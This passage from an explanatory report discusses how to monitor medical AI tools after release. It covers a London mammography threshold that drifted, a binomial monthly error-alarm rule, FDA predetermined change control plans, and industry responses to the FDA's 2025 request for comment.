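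*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) presents a method intended to come closer to measuring accuracy. An ensemble of models estimates how much confidence each answer from a brain-bleed detector deserves, without needing the correct answer or access to the detector's internals. Such a method would still miss any mistake that the models share.

### A mammography threshold that no longer fit

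A tool's outputs can reveal drift before anyone knows the right answers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites in 2023, using a threshold the researchers had set with data from 2016. The table shows the share of women the system and the first human reader would have recalled for further tests.

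| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, the researchers saw that the AI was recalling far more women than they had intended and adjusted the threshold. The AI still separated cancers from healthy breasts equally well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both the older data and the deployment, but the old threshold no longer suited the images. New equipment may be part of the reason, because in the older data the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its older one.

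Missed cancers were much harder to monitor. Doctors found only 73 cancers during the deployment, roughly a dozen a week, and results varied widely from week to week. Counting the cancers that everyone missed takes years of follow-up, and Kelly and colleagues used 39 months for the older data.

### A monthly alarm rule

Expert review needs a rule for deciding when a bad month is more than bad luck. Suppose a certifier accepts a serious error in 2% of a description app's answers, and reviewers check 500 random answers each month. They should expect about 10 errors. If the errors are independent and the true error rate is r, the chance of finding exactly k of them is:

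chance of k errors = [500! ÷ (k! × (500 − k)!)] × rᵏ × (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The sum of these chances for 17 or more errors is the probability that a limit of 17 would trigger an investigation. The last column repeats the calculation for a subgroup that supplies a tenth of the answers, with a limit of 4 errors in 50.

| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 | Months with 17 or more | Subgroup: months with 4 or more in 50 |
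|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (accepted) | 10 | 3% | 2% |
| 3% | 15 | 33% | 6% |
| 4% | 20 | 78% | 14% |
| 6% | 30 | Over 99% | 35% |

The rule raises a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate doubles, the rule has a 78% chance of detecting the change in any given month and about a 95% chance of detecting it within two months. It is more likely than not to miss a rise from 2% to 3% in any given month.

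The rule is far weaker for the subgroup, where the alarm takes about seven months on average to detect a doubling of errors. A limit of 3 would catch the doubling in 32% of months, but would also raise a false alarm in 8%. The main alarm hardly helps, because doubling the errors in a tenth of the answers raises the overall error rate only from 2% to 2.2%, which triggers an investigation in about 5% of months. To give the subgroup the same protection as everyone else, reviewers would have to check 500 of its answers every month.

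Reviewers' mistakes also affect the measured error rate. If they wrongly marked one correct answer in 100 as an error, an app at the accepted rate would appear to have a 3% error rate and trigger an investigation in a third of all months. So the certifier should set the accepted rate using the same reviewers and scoring rules as the monitoring.

This kind of review is nearly useless for monitoring the medicine-pack app's most dangerous error, which is giving the all-clear to a wrong pack. Only about one all-clear in 880 is wrong at home, so a random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one missed pack on average. Testers could instead show the app 200 newly bought wrong packs each month. At 95% sensitivity, they would expect 10 misses. If sensitivity fell to 90%, an alarm set at 17 or more misses would detect the fall in about 79% of months. Buying new packs each month would also test the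 app on the latest packaging.

### Planning changes in advance

Developers often correct drift by changing the software, but the change can also do harm. US device makers must generally ask the FDA for permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for specified changes as part of the original submission.

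FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued that August, says what a plan should contain:

- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, for each change alone and for all of them together.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, write that a company can make the changes listed in its plan without a new submission, but only if it follows the plan exactly. In the 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA says that makers should compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. If a version misses its pass mark, the maker should not release it.

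One of the agency's examples is software that analyzes skin lesions. The maker could add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. Switching to a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients instead of doctors, would need a new submission because the plan covered neither. If the medicine-pack app needed clearance, the same reasoning would suggest these answers:

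| Change to the app | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Support a new phone that meets the planned camera specification | No, if it passes the planned tests |
| Retrain to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | No, if it passes the planned tests |
| Do the same retraining but test it against a different reference standard | Probably |
| Check labels in a language outside the original claim | Probably |
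| Identify loose tablets | Yes |

Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

These plans suit changes that the maker controls. The guidance calls for specific changes that the maker can test, and a supplier's unknown future update is not specific. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers could use contracts and technical controls to deal with updates to rented models, according to Covington. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available for several months. The app could stay on that version while the maker ran the new one on the same questions without showing users its answers. Rerunning a small fixed test every day would help the maker notice unannounced changes.

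The discussion paper also suggests a voluntary file in which model developers would give the FDA confidential information about their models. Applied Clinical Trials notes that filing it would not authorize any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show its product was safe. If a supplier won't promise to give notice of updates, a certifier should refuse to certify any function where an error could injure someone.

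### Who acts when errors reach the limit

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting both a warning threshold and a stop threshold. In the monthly review, these could be 17 and 25 errors. An app with the accepted 2% error rate would almost never reach 25 errors, while one with triple that rate would reach 25 in about 85% of months.

If the error count reached the warning level, the maker would investigate and the reviewers would draw a second sample. If it reached the stop level, the certifier would suspend the certificate for the affected function until someone had found the cause. The certifier, or a reviewer it appoints, should choose the sample and count the errors, because the maker has an incentive to find fewer errors.

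*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists possible responses, from reviewing and recalibrating a system to restricting or withdrawing it. If an update caused the errors, restoring the previous version is usually the fastest remedy. If the model is rented, this works only if the supplier still offers that version. If the app misreads one company's new boxes, it can be set to give no answer for that brand and keep working for the rest. Withdrawing the whole app would leave some users with nobody to ask, so it makes sense only when a narrower restriction would not protect them.

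The app itself needs to display a restriction when users try to use the affected function. An old version that works offline could keep giving answers after a suspension. The certificate could require the app to confirm regularly that its version is still approved, and to stop checking medicines if it can't.

### The FDA's 2025 request and the replies

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which proposed no new rules, said that static tests are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA also asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, how companies respond when performance declines, and how they balance expert review with automated monitoring.

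Industry groups replied that existing controls were enough to monitor AI-assisted devices. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, AdvaMed said the answer was "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that quality rules already require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. The device company Olympus agreed, adding that manufacturers already collect device logs. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, wanted oversight to depend on risk, with mandatory post-release studies for high-risk devices.

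The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to change how companies report harm. The current reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injury and death, but none for problems specific to AI, such as invented findings or drift.

The manufacturers are right that a monthly review could fit inside an existing quality system. But feedback and complaints mostly reveal errors that somebody has noticed, so a company could handle complaints well and still not know that its tool was missing more cases. The hospitals' proposal would make reports more informative but has the same limitation. A certifier should require a method for finding unnoticed errors, whether or not it calls this a new framework.

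### Trading evidence before release for monitoring afterwards

Arnold & Porter reports that in the August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

The best argument for the trade is that some problems appear only in use. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* combined 45 studies and found that sensitivity was 7–8% lower in practice than on benchmarks. Google's mammography threshold was wrong for 2023 even though the researchers had nearly 116,000 older mammograms. Testing the system on more images from those earlier years would probably not have exposed the problem.

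But monitoring finds errors after people have relied on them. Suppose the description app gives 100,000 answers a month and its error rate doubles to 4%. Users then receive 2,000 extra wrong answers a month, or about 2,600 on average before the alarm sounds. The subgroup with a tenth of the answers would receive about 1,400 extra wrong answers before its own alarm sounds.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the trade. The agency's earlier guidance allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Current quality rules call for new verification when a maker changes a device's design, but a generative tool's performance may drift without any distinct change.

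The trade-off seems reasonable for a function such as matching socks, where reviewers can spot errors in a photograph and a mistake does little harm. It is a poor one for checking the strength of a blood thinner, because a random review would rarely include a miss, and by the time it did, the user might already have swallowed the tablet. For such functions, a shadow deployment like the one in London can supply much of the missing evidence before release.
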